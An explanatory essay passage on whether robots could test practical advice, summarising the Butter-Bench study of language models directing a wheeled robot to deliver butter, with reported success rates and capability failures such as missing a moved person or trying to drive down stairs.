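A robot could test advice without tiring, repeating the same recipe a hundred times in the same way, but it would first have to be able to work in an ordinary home. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could direct a small wheeled robot to deliver butter to someone in an office. The robot had a camera and could make a map, but it had no arms, so a person had to take the butter from its tray. The model chose actions such as driving forward, taking a photograph or sending a message.

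The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts at six tasks, while three people who controlled the robot remotely averaged 95%. The people had the same tools and hadn't seen the building's layout, so the robot's hardware doesn't explain the difference. The individual scores are rough because each model tried each task only five times. The models are from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

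Some of the failures would matter for a robot that tests recipes. Every model failed every attempt at a task that required the robot to notice that the person it was looking for had moved, and then to ask where they were. In another task, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 announced the delivery and headed back to its charger six seconds later. A recipe tester that didn't wait for confirmation would put the dough in the oven on schedule without checking whether it had risen. During testing, some models tried to drive down stairs until Sharrock and colleagues told them that the robot had wheels.

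Butter-Bench deliberately does not test manual skill. According to Sharrock and colleagues, robot companies often use a language model to plan and a second model to control the movements, and the second model currently limits how well robots do jobs such as folding clothes and unloading dishwashers. A robot would need both models to work well to knead dough or replace a phone's screen.

A skilled robot would still be an imperfect substitute for the people who will use the advice. It could show that certain quantities and temperatures produce a good loaf. Because it would handle the dough the same way each time, a bad loaf would more clearly be due to the recipe. But it wouldn't make a beginner's mistakes, so a recipe could pass without the warnings that beginners need. It also couldn't report whether a squat hurts.
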